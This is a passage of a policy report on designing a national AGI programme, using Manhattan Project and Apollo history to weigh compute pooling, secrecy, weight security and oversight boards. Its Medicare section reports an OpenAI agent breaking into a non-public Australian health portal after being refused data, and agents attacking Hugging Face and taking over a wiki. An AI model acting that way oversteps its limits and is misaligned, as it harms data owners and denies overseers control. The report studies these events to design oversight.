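A merged project's compute might also grow more slowly if private investors stopped paying for its chips. Suppose the project starts with four times the compute of any one developer, but its compute then grows threefold a year instead of fivefold. An independent developer still growing fivefold a year would catch up in about 2.7 years.

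Forethought adds that centralisation would probably bring more bureaucracy and less innovation. Two teams with identical compute can progress at very different speeds, depending on whom they hire, which experiments they choose and how quickly they find errors. A country with four developers benefits from whichever is run best, but a country with only one depends on having picked good managers and has no domestic rival to compare them with to tell whether they are slow. These losses are hard to measure, but they could easily outweigh the small gain in compute.

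### Racing at home and abroad

A government may want a single project even if it wouldn't finish sooner, so that its developers stop racing each other and have time to make their systems safe. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this argument in their note for Forethought.

A single project can pause for a safety test without a domestic competitor overtaking it. But teams inside the project may still compete, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Rivalry also leads companies to examine one another's models for faults, publish safety research to look responsible and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Forethought concludes that one project would reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much.

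The effect on China is harder to predict. A faster American project might make the race less intense, because a country with a longer lead has more time to stop and test. If pooling gained 7 to 10 months and China did not respond, the American lead would roughly double from the nine months that the US government estimates.

China might well respond by merging its own AI developers. If each country merged four equal developers and compute grew at the same rate in both, each would gain the same number of months and the American lead would not change. If American compute was already more concentrated than China's, China would gain more from merging and the lead would shrink. China might also take over its companies faster than the United States could, and might try harder to steal model weights or disrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan.

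*Compute Forecast* assumes that China will keep about 12% of the world's AI compute and unify it in one national effort. Epoch AI attributes about the same share to OpenAI alone. On these numbers, a unified China could match the largest American developer. This is a reason to plan to pool American compute if China pools its own first. It is a weaker reason for the United States to go first, because an American merger could prompt China to do the same.

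A government that has justified a project by the need to beat China will also find a pause politically hard to explain, even when its lead is large enough to allow one. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would intensify the race with China, but its researchers have little confidence in this view. They say they could be wrong if China lacks the compute to compete or if the American merger goes surprisingly well.

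If the purpose of a merger is to make time for safety work, the planner should decide before the project starts how many of the months gained will go to that work, and under what conditions. Otherwise the project's managers will be under pressure to use all of them to build a more capable model.

### Comparing the schedules

The schedules of past programmes start and end at different points, so they are an unreliable guide to how quickly a new one could finish. The table lists what each programme inherited, because years of work may have preceded its official start.

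| Programme | Start | End | Time | What it inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | June 1942, approval of the Army's takeover | July 1945, first test | 3 years | More than 3 years of research |
| Soviet bomb | August 1945, special committee | August 1949, first test | 4 years | A wartime laboratory and a stolen design |
| Polaris | 1956 | 1960, first patrol | About 4 years | Work on an earlier missile with the Army |
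| Apollo | May 1961, Kennedy's commitment | July 1969, first landing | 8 years | Rocket engines begun in the 1950s |
| Warp Speed | May 2020, announcement | December 2020, first authorised vaccine | 7 months | Years of mRNA research, and trials already under way |
| Soviet Moon landing | August 1964, approval | 1974, cancellation | 10 years, no landing | A lead in early spaceflight |

The programmes in the top five rows are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to a new programme's chances. Imagine 20 crash programmes that all build their factories early. Five succeed and become famous, and 15 fail and are forgotten. A historian who studies only the famous five will find early building in every one and may conclude that it causes success, although it was just as common among the failures. Scherer knows of no systematic evidence on how widely planners use parallel approaches,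 though he suspects the best-known cases are fairly typical.

The Soviet Moon programme, in the bottom row, is only a partial correction, because it is a well-known failure and nobody has a full list of the lesser-known ones. It does show that a national programme can run for a decade with government money and able people and still miss its goal.

Before promising a date, a planner should look for cancelled programmes with a similar goal and ask what the new programme will inherit. A project that takes over a working frontier developer starts with its models, software and experienced staff. A new government laboratory would have to build the models and software and hire the staff, and its schedule should allow time for this.

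## Deciding what to keep secret

A programme can hide its existence, its goal, its methods or its product. The Manhattan Project hid all four until August 1945. Polaris had a public goal and a secret design, and Apollo was open about nearly everything. A planner should decide separately whether to hide each one, because each kind of secrecy has its own drawbacks.

### Existence and goal

A large programme's existence is the hardest thing to hide. In 1940 a committee of American scientists persuaded most of their colleagues to stop publishing sensitive work on uranium, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The historian Stanley Goldberg recounts in *Big Science* (1995) that, after the war, many scientists outside the project said they had inferred from the sudden lack of papers that a secret effort was under way. The Soviet physicist Georgy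 Flerov noticed the same gap and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942.

The Army's censors read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium. But the Office advised the Army to allow harmless local stories about the sites, because total silence would attract more attention. Information still leaked, and later that year several Tennessee newspapers quoted an official who said the works at Oak Ridge were making a weapon that might end the war.

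An AI programme that draws several gigawatts would show up in satellite pictures and electricity contracts. A small research project is easier to hide and may benefit from secrecy. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) models government research teams that can work secretly or publicly while they test and build prototypes. In the model, secrecy helps risky projects with large potential rewards get through this early phase. A government could therefore keep an unusual idea secret while a few people test it, and announce the programme when it needs a power station.

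### Compartmentalisation and where it loosened

The Manhattan Project gave workers only the information they needed for their jobs. It divided plant blueprints so that no single reader learned much about the whole plant, and told suppliers to make and assemble equipment in different places. Managers at the electromagnetic plant gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making.

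The same rule governed contact between laboratories. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could share. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and ruled out several subjects, including production schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to visit Chicago. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum.

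Inside Los Alamos, information moved more freely. Scientists, administrators and their secretaries wore white badges showing the highest level of clearance, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory also ran a weekly meeting on technical problems. According to a laboratory history held by OSTI, the Department of Energy's document service, Groves complained about how much the speakers discussed the wider project. Oppenheimer replied that the meetings improved morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules, although Los Alamos needed the schedules.

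Los Alamos needed more freedom to share information because nobody could yet divide bomb design into separate tasks. A change in the explosives affected the metalwork and the physics. When measurements in 1944 ruled out the gun design for plutonium, the laboratory reorganised around the alternative within two weeks. It would have been much harder to reassign people who knew only their own part of the old design.

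The physicist Richard Feynman recalled a group of soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, which was nine times their earlier rate. They also invented better methods, which Feynman attributed to their new understanding of the work. This is one man's recollection, but it shows how secrecy can waste the talents of people already trusted to be on the site.

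Secrecy could also be dangerous. Workers at Oak Ridge handled uranium solutions without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. Feynman went there to explain the risk after scientists at Los Alamos discovered the problem. Staff at an AI data centre similarly need to know whether the model they are running can break into other computers.

Borpujari (2025), in *Adaptive Secrecy in the Making of the Atomic Bomb*, concludes from the history of the Manhattan Project that practices of sharing and concealment shifted with the balance between creating knowledge and protecting it. A planner should therefore review the secrecy rules at each stage of the work, because rules that suit a factory with a fixed design may harm a laboratory that is still looking for one.

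### Secrecy as a way to manage people

Groves defended compartmentalisation as good management as well as good security. He thought it made people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) reports Goldberg's view that Groves had a genius for building large organisations. Groves broke an enormous job into manageable pieces and put them back together.

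This explains how compartmentalisation could help at Hanford and Oak Ridge, where thousands of builders had to follow settled plans. But the need for focus is a weak reason for secrecy in research, because a manager can give a physicist one clear task without hiding everyone else's. Compartmentalisation also depends on the few people who can see the whole project. If Groves and his closest advisers missed a connection between two laboratories, hardly anyone else could have noticed it.

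The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had hidden a way to produce enough uranium for bombs, and that the country could otherwise have had them 18 months earlier. Nobody can test that figure, and Szilard was then campaigning against military control of atomic energy. Edward Condon, another leading physicist, left Los Alamos after a month, partly because of the secrecy. James Franck accepted that the Army had to be strict, but still thought the policy had wasted talent and precious time.

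### The spies it missed

Groves's counter-intelligence organisation had eleven branch offices by the end of the war. Its agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers, and acted as bodyguards for leading scientists. They found about a hundred cases of espionage, but no confirmed enemy sabotage and no sign of German spying. They also broke up Soviet attempts to get information from the laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago.

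Groves would take a security risk to save time. In July 1943 he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance even though an Army investigator suspected the physicist still had Communist connections. Oppenheimer turned out to be a good choice, and the most damaging spies at Los Alamos had attracted much less suspicion.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the United States with the British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his spying from June 1945, but he had started in Britain several years earlier. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, approached Soviet agents himself in late 1944 and gave them information about the same design. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied sketches of parts for the explosives. Britain imprisoned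 Fuchs in 1950, but the United States never prosecuted Hall.

Fuchs and Hall both worked on the plutonium bomb, so they needed to know much of what they gave away. Stricter compartments might have kept them from learning about other parts of the project, but not about their own. George Koval, a Soviet agent at Oak Ridge, checked radiation levels, which took him into many buildings. An AI programme will also have engineers who work across many systems, and it should monitor their access especially closely.

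The stolen atomic bomb design is often said to have saved the Soviet Union a year or two. A stolen AI model would save a thief far more time, because anyone with enough suitable chips could use it immediately.

### The measured cost of secrecy

The best measurements of the harm secrecy does come from patents. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. An inventor who received an order could not disclose the invention, get a patent or appeal. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. They covered technologies including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials.

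Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with the rest would be misleading. Gross instead relied on the government having lifted most of the secrecy orders on the same day, 30 November 1945, which meant that an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years but one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and filing year, and looked at whether the difference changed with the length of secrecy. He identified 8,475 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because many of them stayed secret after the war.

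Longer secrecy led to less later invention. Among patents from outside OSRD's contractors, secret ones filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely, after adjustment, to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, which had been secret for longer. The difference appeared mainly in inventions from three or four years later and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-up inventions rather than a permanent loss of the original ideas.

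Firms that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without OSRD contracts accounted for most of the effect. These firms may have stopped inventing, or they may have kept their inventions secret. DuPont's catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but about 10% of those from patents that officials had not reviewed.

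Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations for OSRD's own contractors. This may be partly because these contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers. An AI programme could copy this by letting vetted researchers at different companies share restricted methods.

The secrecy orders seem to have worked, at least in keeping information from the public. New technical words from the secret patents became more common in books only after the government lifted the orders. This is little evidence of what foreign spies learned.

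### Weights, methods, capabilities and plans

Model weights deserve the strictest protection, because a thief who copies them gets the finished product. Their size makes them slow to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the only connection out of the building carries 10 megabits a second, copying the file takes about 18 days, which gives guards time to notice. A thief could compress the file, so other defences are needed too. Outside testers can still examine the model by sending it questions, without receiving a copy.

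Training methods are much harder to guard. Limits on file transfers can't stop a researcher from remembering an important idea and taking it to a new employer. Secrecy about methods also does the most damage to research, as the experience of Los Alamos suggests. A programme should protect the few details that give it a real lead, and only for as long as the lead is likely to last. It should publish methods that make models safer, unless they would also help an attacker.

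If a government hides a model's dangerous capability, such as finding faults in software, hospitals and power companies cannot prepare for it. Rivals may also imagine something worse than the truth, as the Americans did about Germany's atomic work in 1942. CSIS sees a similar problem with AI, and wants security teams to manage what adversaries believe so that secrecy does not speed up an arms race. A programme can publish the general results of its tests but withhold the working details of an attack.

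Plans include budgets, schedules, locations and intended uses. A government has good reason to hide a planned military operation or the layout of a guarded building, but much less reason to hide a delivery date from a team that depends on it, as Groves did at Los Alamos. Budgets are hard to keep secret for long in a democracy because legislators have to approve them.

### What it takes to stop a state thief

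The 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
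| 3 | A criminal gang, or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A programme that expects a state to try to steal its model weights needs at least level 4, and level 5 if its model is that state's main target. It has to keep very few copies of the weights, let very few people reach them, and require two people to approve any unusual access. It also needs chips that keep the weights encrypted while the model is running, checks on suppliers, and regular trial attacks by skilled teams. At level 5, the networks used for training and research have to be completely isolated. RAND thought this would take years of further work and help from the government's security agencies.

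Isolation conflicts with selling the model. A company with millions of customers has to run copies on many internet-connected machines. It could keep its newest, unreleased model in isolation and accept more risk with older ones. A secret project without customers could isolate everything, but would give up the income and wide use that customers provide.

Little public evidence shows which level each developer has reached in 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, designed mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic did not claim that it would stop a state programme aimed specifically at the company, so the standard was probably closest to RAND's level 3. The AI 2027 scenario, also from 2025, assumed that the leading developer would be at level 2 in early 2026 and working towards level 3. A company's description of its own defences and a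 forecast are poor substitutes for a test. Until a skilled team has tried and failed to steal the weights, a government should assume that a determined state could do it.

### Guarding one project or several

Supporters of a single project argue that it would be easier to guard. Forethought accepts two parts of this argument, that a thief would have fewer security systems to attack and that the project would probably get more money and closer help from the government.

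Suppose each of four developers has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 34%, so merging the four into one project would reduce the overall risk even if the project had a 30% chance of theft. If the government instead halved the risk at each developer, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 19%, and merging would be better only if the project's risk were lower than that.

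The merged project might not manage that. It would be a more valuable target, so Forethought expects more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. A theft would also do more damage if the project's model was well ahead of anything the four companies would have built. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than all the companies it replaced.

The number of people with access to the weights may matter more than the number of projects. If one person in a thousand would steal for a foreign state, a group of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. A single project that gave 3,000 people access would be more exposed to this risk than four companies that gave it to 75 each.

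Forethought concludes that a single project's model weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder, and it does not know which effect would be larger. It thinks merging the developers is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. Security is therefore a doubtful reason to merge developers, particularly as the government can offer much of the same protection to separate ones. CSIS proposes teams of counter-intelligence agents, data scientists and cyber specialists to help companies understand how foreign states would attack them. A government could send such teams to several developers and make strong security a condition of its contracts.

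### Choosing a level of secrecy

The table gives a starting point for a large programme, with a sign that each kind of secrecy has gone too far.

| Item | Suggested choice | Sign that secrecy has gone too far |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public once the programme needs large sites | Officials deny what local newspapers have already reported |
| Goal | Public in outline, with specific military uses secret | Staff cannot say what would count as success |
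| Model weights | Secret, with the fewest possible people able to copy them | Safety testers cannot run the tests they need |
| Training methods | Secret for a fixed period, but shared among vetted teams | Two teams repeat the same failed experiment |
| Capabilities | Test results public, details useful to an attacker secret | Defenders first learn of a dangerous ability from an attack |
| Plans | Budget and broad schedule public, security arrangements secret | A team misses a deadline because nobody told it another team's dates |

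Officials tend to leave secrecy in place because they are blamed for leaks more often than for delays. During the war, a patent secrecy order had no end date, and all four reviewing agencies had to agree to lift it. Since Congress changed the law in 1951, orders have expired after a year unless an agency asks to renew them, and inventors can appeal. An AI programme could apply the same rule to everything except the weights of its current models, so officials would have to justify any other secrecy every year.

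## Arranging outside oversight

Requiring the programme to justify its secrecy every year helps only if someone outside it can read the reasons and object. Hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project could do this. Apollo had public budgets and regular hearings, but Congress did not see an internal review that severely criticised the spacecraft's builder until after three astronauts had died.

### How Congress paid for the bomb

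President Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Congress never openly voted money for them. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the money came from sums Congress gave the Army Corps of Engineers and from a fund he supervised called "Expediting Production". When the War Department wanted more, its witnesses told a House subcommittee in secret session that a special project accounted for the large amounts, and described the project only in general terms.

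Secretary of War Henry Stimson spoke to the Speaker of the House and other leaders in about early 1944, roughly a year after Roosevelt's approval. That year Congress authorised $800 million for the bomb without realising it, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

Many members of Congress knew something was going on, because the project employed 120,000 people and constituents complained of waste and expensive housing. Senator Harry Truman's committee, which investigated war spending, decided to visit Hanford. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center. Patterson talked Congressman Albert Engel out of a visit around the time Stimson briefed the leaders. In February 1945 Patterson told another House subcommittee, in closed session, that the project had spent $1.2 billion, which turned out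 to be more than half of its eventual cost. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

Engel did object, and threatened to demand an investigation. On 24 February Patterson and Groves met him and two colleagues. Patterson said he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Vannevar Bush backed it, the country's most capable companies ran it and Groves worked on it full time. The congressmen had to judge a billion-dollar programme by the reputations of the people in charge. As a compromise, Engel's colleagues suggested a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended giving Engel the breakdown, and also suggested letting two senators and two congressmen tour the main sites.

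The Army had reason to worry about leaks. Engel had dictated a letter about the project to a stenographer, which Patterson thought indiscreet. But a spy would have learned very little about how to make a bomb from the cost of roads and houses, and the Army could have shown those costs to a few members of Congress much earlier. The members also needed the original budget to see that the $1.2 billion was more than twice the $500 million Roosevelt had approved in December 1942.

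### The Phillips review and the Apollo 1 fire

By late 1965 North American Aviation was behind schedule and over budget on both the Apollo capsule and the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. General Samuel Phillips, Apollo's programme director, took a team to the company for two weeks. The *Phillips Report* (1965) found that the company's cost estimate for ten second stages had more than tripled, and that important tests and deliveries had slipped by over a year. The company shipped hardware with thousands of hours of work still to do, and NASA's inspectors caught many faults that the company's inspectors had missed. Phillips wrote to the company's president that he could find no "substantive basis for confidence in future performance".

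NASA's administrator, James Webb, was apparently unaware of the report, and nobody at the agency told Congress about it. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center points out that NASA's authorising legislation already required the agency to keep Congress fully informed. This requirement was so general that officials had to decide for themselves what counted as information.

On 27 January 1967, a fire in an Apollo capsule killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a test on the launch pad. Pure oxygen filled the cabin, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. A month later, Senator Walter Mondale asked NASA about the Phillips report. He was acting on a reporter's tip, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. One official answered that he knew of "no unusual General Phillips report". Congress first got a copy through unofficial sources. By May, the same officials were calling Phillips's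 work a high-level review.

Congress would probably not have prevented the fire even if it had read the report in 1966. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) found that nobody at NASA or North American, including the astronauts, had recognised the test as hazardous, although NASA had paid for research on fires in pure oxygen. Earlier capsules had used the gas safely, and officials believed they had removed every source of ignition, although the cabin still held flammable material. Time reported that North American's president said pad testing had seemed "almost mundane and routine". Bad workmanship may still have contributed, though nobody can prove it. The most likely cause was an electrical arc, and investigators found poor wiring in the capsule, which had been on the production line when Phillips visited.

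Before the Apollo 1 fire, Congress had lacked honest reports about management, and NASA had lacked a safety reviewer with no stake in the launch date. After the fire, NASA set up a flight safety office independent of the flight programme, classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and restricted flammable material in the cabin. Congress ordered the agency to appoint an outside Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The Senate committee expected the first crewed flight to come 17 or 18 months late, and NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost rose by $472 million, largely because of the delay.

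Two members of the committee, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, thought a renewed promise to keep Congress informed was too vague. They wanted NASA to report promptly when:

- a major contract, for example one worth more than $20 million, was heading for a 15% overrun;
- a contractor missed major deadlines more than five times in a year, or missed one badly enough to disrupt a large project;
- a contractor's problems were serious enough to need an exceptional review.

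NASA might have argued that the rule on exceptional reviews did not apply, since American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* says a visit like Phillips's was not unusual. The cost rule left much less room for argument, because a tripled estimate is far past 15%. Mondale complained that NASA had a habit of "swamping Congress with engineering details and starving it for policy and management information". Legislators can avoid this by choosing a few figures in advance and requiring a report whenever one passes a set limit.

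### The Medicare breach of 2026

Governments now learn much of what they know about frontier AI from the companies that develop it. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased agent, a model that can use computers to carry out tasks by itself, on research into medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, and opened files that were not public. The table combines emails and text messages from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) with the public announcement described in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

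| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security faults | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
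| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he apologised and said the company should have sent partial information sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

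Australia is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome that. If the law had given the company three days to report the breach after recording it, Services Australia would have heard at least 26 days sooner. But a deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach in its own records, during a review it began after its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Nor would it have shortened the nine days the news took to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

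Outsiders also can't tell how many incidents firms keep to themselves. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI then acknowledged a need for more transparency (Reuters, 2026).

But governments still need the firms' reports. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and has notified more than 100 organisations. Few government agencies could run that search. A government can require firms to keep the records, set a deadline for searching them and let inspectors check a sample. Public ownership would not remove the need for these requirements, since NASA's officials were just as reluctant to pass on bad news as OpenAI's.

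### Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a single project

In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse designed safeguards for a project that would put AGI development under the US government's direct control. Many of them could operate inside a secret programme. One of the safeguards, a board, is the hardest to reconcile with full secrecy because its power depends on a law.

**Reporting triggers.** Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance, and whenever "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown by a set multiple. Among the leading companies in 2025, OpenAI ran its own checks at a multiple of two, Anthropic at four and Google DeepMind at six. If effective compute grew fivefold a year, a twofold trigger would produce a report about every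 5 months, and a sixfold trigger about every 13. The level that triggers a report should be well below the level that triggers a pause, so that managers have time to act.

Triggered reports can be kept secret, so the Manhattan Project could have used them. A few cleared legislators could have received a report when spending passed the $500 million that Roosevelt had approved. At NASA, a cost trigger would have revealed the trouble at North American Aviation, but a list of known hazards would not have prompted a report before the Apollo 1 fire, because nobody had listed the test as hazardous. An AI project that reported only when its systems gained a listed ability would have the same weakness, which is a good reason to keep the quarterly reports.

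Staff who thought the work unsafe could take their case to a three-person panel outside their chain of command, as staff can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power. They could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them, and they could appeal. Contractors' employees would have the same right. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants whistleblower law to protect people who have a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, because specific dangers from AI are hard to prove in advance.

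Secrecy weakens a panel that hears staff concerns more than it weakens reporting triggers. Oak Ridge workers who did not know their uranium was dangerous had no reason to complain. The scientists who objected in 1945 to using the bomb on Japan understood what they had built, but the government did not have to answer them. A secret project would have to tell staff what could go wrong in their own work and let the panel see information from every compartment. Even then, the panel could consider only worries that somebody had, and nobody had the right worry about the Apollo capsule.

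**Pause protocols.** Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through one designated person, who would have no contact with the model and so could not be persuaded by it. Whoever requested the pause would have to justify it within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse the rule. The damage would be small if most false alarms ended quickly, since twenty one-hour pauses would delay a 100-day training run by less than one day.

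The project would also stop before and after the main stage of training, before its own staff used the model, and before the model got access to more systems. At each point the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. A rule like this might have saved the Apollo crew. NASA took few precautions because it had not classed the test as hazardous. If every crewed test had required a safety case, somebody would have had to justify sealing the crew in a cabin full of oxygen and flammable material.

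Secrecy would not have prevented such a review of the first atomic bomb test. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Manhattan Project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. No outside body had the job of checking the physicists' calculations. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for an AI model much more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects the rule to cause delays. He thinks the project should accept them, though a government that set up its project to win a race may not be willing to.

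Congress could create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or refuse the training of larger models and certain internal uses of them. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others. It could be patterned on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. That board has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three may belong to one party. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority for the most serious decisions. If a five-member board needed four votes, no party could approve a dangerous step alone.

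The existing nuclear board shows that outsiders can examine highly classified work if its existence is public. A project as secret as the Manhattan Project could not have such a board, because the Senate can't openly confirm its overseers without revealing that it exists. The Manhattan Project's nearest equivalent was the Interim Committee of 1945, which only gave advice. The four physicists who advised the committee were not full members.

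An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse separates risk estimates from decisions about what to do, because people who want to go ahead may understate the risk.

Apollo had something like the audit but no risk team. Phillips's team examined cost, schedules and quality well, but nobody had the job of estimating the chance that a routine test would kill a crew. The team's findings also went only to the managers and the contractor. An AI project's auditors would need to report directly to the board and to Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the job, whose right to do so could be set in law. This would also work for a secret project, as long as some legislators were cleared to read the findings.

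### When a project can ignore its board

Forethought doubts that such checks would survive once a project became very powerful, and this is a serious objection to the whole design. The project's leaders might control systems that no outsider could match, and might tell the president that obeying the board would hand victory to China. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal mostly doesn't address the concentration of power, though one of its emergency plans covers an attempt by insiders to seize power. The precedents are also discouraging. The Department of Energy has to answer the nuclear board's recommendations but may reject them. In the 1940s, Congress controlled the Army's money and Truman's committee had legal powers of investigation, but the committee held off when the secretary of war asked it to.

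The best reply is that the board would vote before each large training run, when the model that might make the project too powerful does not yet exist and the project still needs money, chips and staff from a government that can withhold them. Congress could give the board more power by releasing funds for each stage only after it had voted. This reply fails if a model turns out far more capable than the board expected, or if the project trains one without telling the board. The board would therefore need its own technical staff inside the data centres.

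A public law arguably also makes defiance visible. Board members could resign and say why, and a court or Congress could step in. This is a real deterrent when the project's existence is public, but a weak one if its leaders can classify the dispute.

Defenders of a single project could fairly object that private companies already concentrate power and have no binding board. But rival companies can at least expose one another's failures, and their governments can still regulate them. If a single project escaped its board's control, the government would have no other domestic developer to turn to. A government that can't establish the board in law before the project starts has a good reason to keep several developers.

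### The minimum for each model

The deadlines in this table are suggestions. A planner could change them, but should fix them before the work begins.

| Purpose | Single project | Contractor programme |
|---|---|---|
| Following the money | Cleared legislators from both parties see the original budget and the spending to date before each large vote | Public budget, with a report when a major contract heads for a 15% overrun |
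| Getting bad news | Every critical internal review reaches those legislators within 30 days | Every exceptional review of a contractor reaches a legislative committee within 30 days |
| Learning of accidents and breaches | Staff report directly to an inspector general as well as to their managers | Firms tell a government desk, staffed day and night, within three days of suspecting one |
| Approving dangerous steps | A board with a legal veto votes at fixed stages | An independent safety panel reports before the central staff pays for the next stage |
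| Hearing dissent | A cleared panel that can see across compartments | A panel outside the firm, open to all its staff |
| Checking the facts | Inspectors and risk analysts have their own technical staff and report to the board unedited | Contracts let inspectors read records and test models |

The single project needs the stronger version in most rows because it has no domestic competitor and few journalists can see inside it. If its existence is secret, legislators can still be briefed and the inspector general can still work, but the board can't have the public legal standing it needs. The government should therefore announce the project before any large model is trained there.

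The contractor programme can put most of its requirements into contracts, but contracts bind only the firms it pays. Other developers would not have to meet these requirements without a law like the one Australia is considering.

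## Keeping the power to direct and stop the work

A contract can bind the government as well as the firm. In 2026 the US defence department wanted to use an AI model in ways its supplier had ruled out, and the dispute went to two courts. A government that relies on contractors has to keep enough control to redirect the work, stop it and use the results. A single project gives the government that control from the start, but it is less clear whether anyone else can restrain the project.

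### What a contract gives the government

US government contracts normally let an agency end the work for its own convenience, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The agency then pays for the work already done and for the cost of winding it down. It can also issue a stop-work order, which halts the job for up to 90 days while officials decide what to do. Both powers cover only the work in the contract. If a developer trains its next model with investors' money, cancelling a government contract will not stop the training.

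Rights to the results depend largely on who paid for them. Under long-standing US defence purchasing rules, the government can use software more or less freely if it paid for all the development. If it shared the cost, it can usually use the software for government purposes. If the firm paid alone, the government's rights are much narrower, and it normally accepts the same licence as other customers for a commercial product. Private investors paid for today's frontier models, so a government that buys access to one can use it only in the ways it manages to negotiate.

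### The dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the defence department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The usage policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

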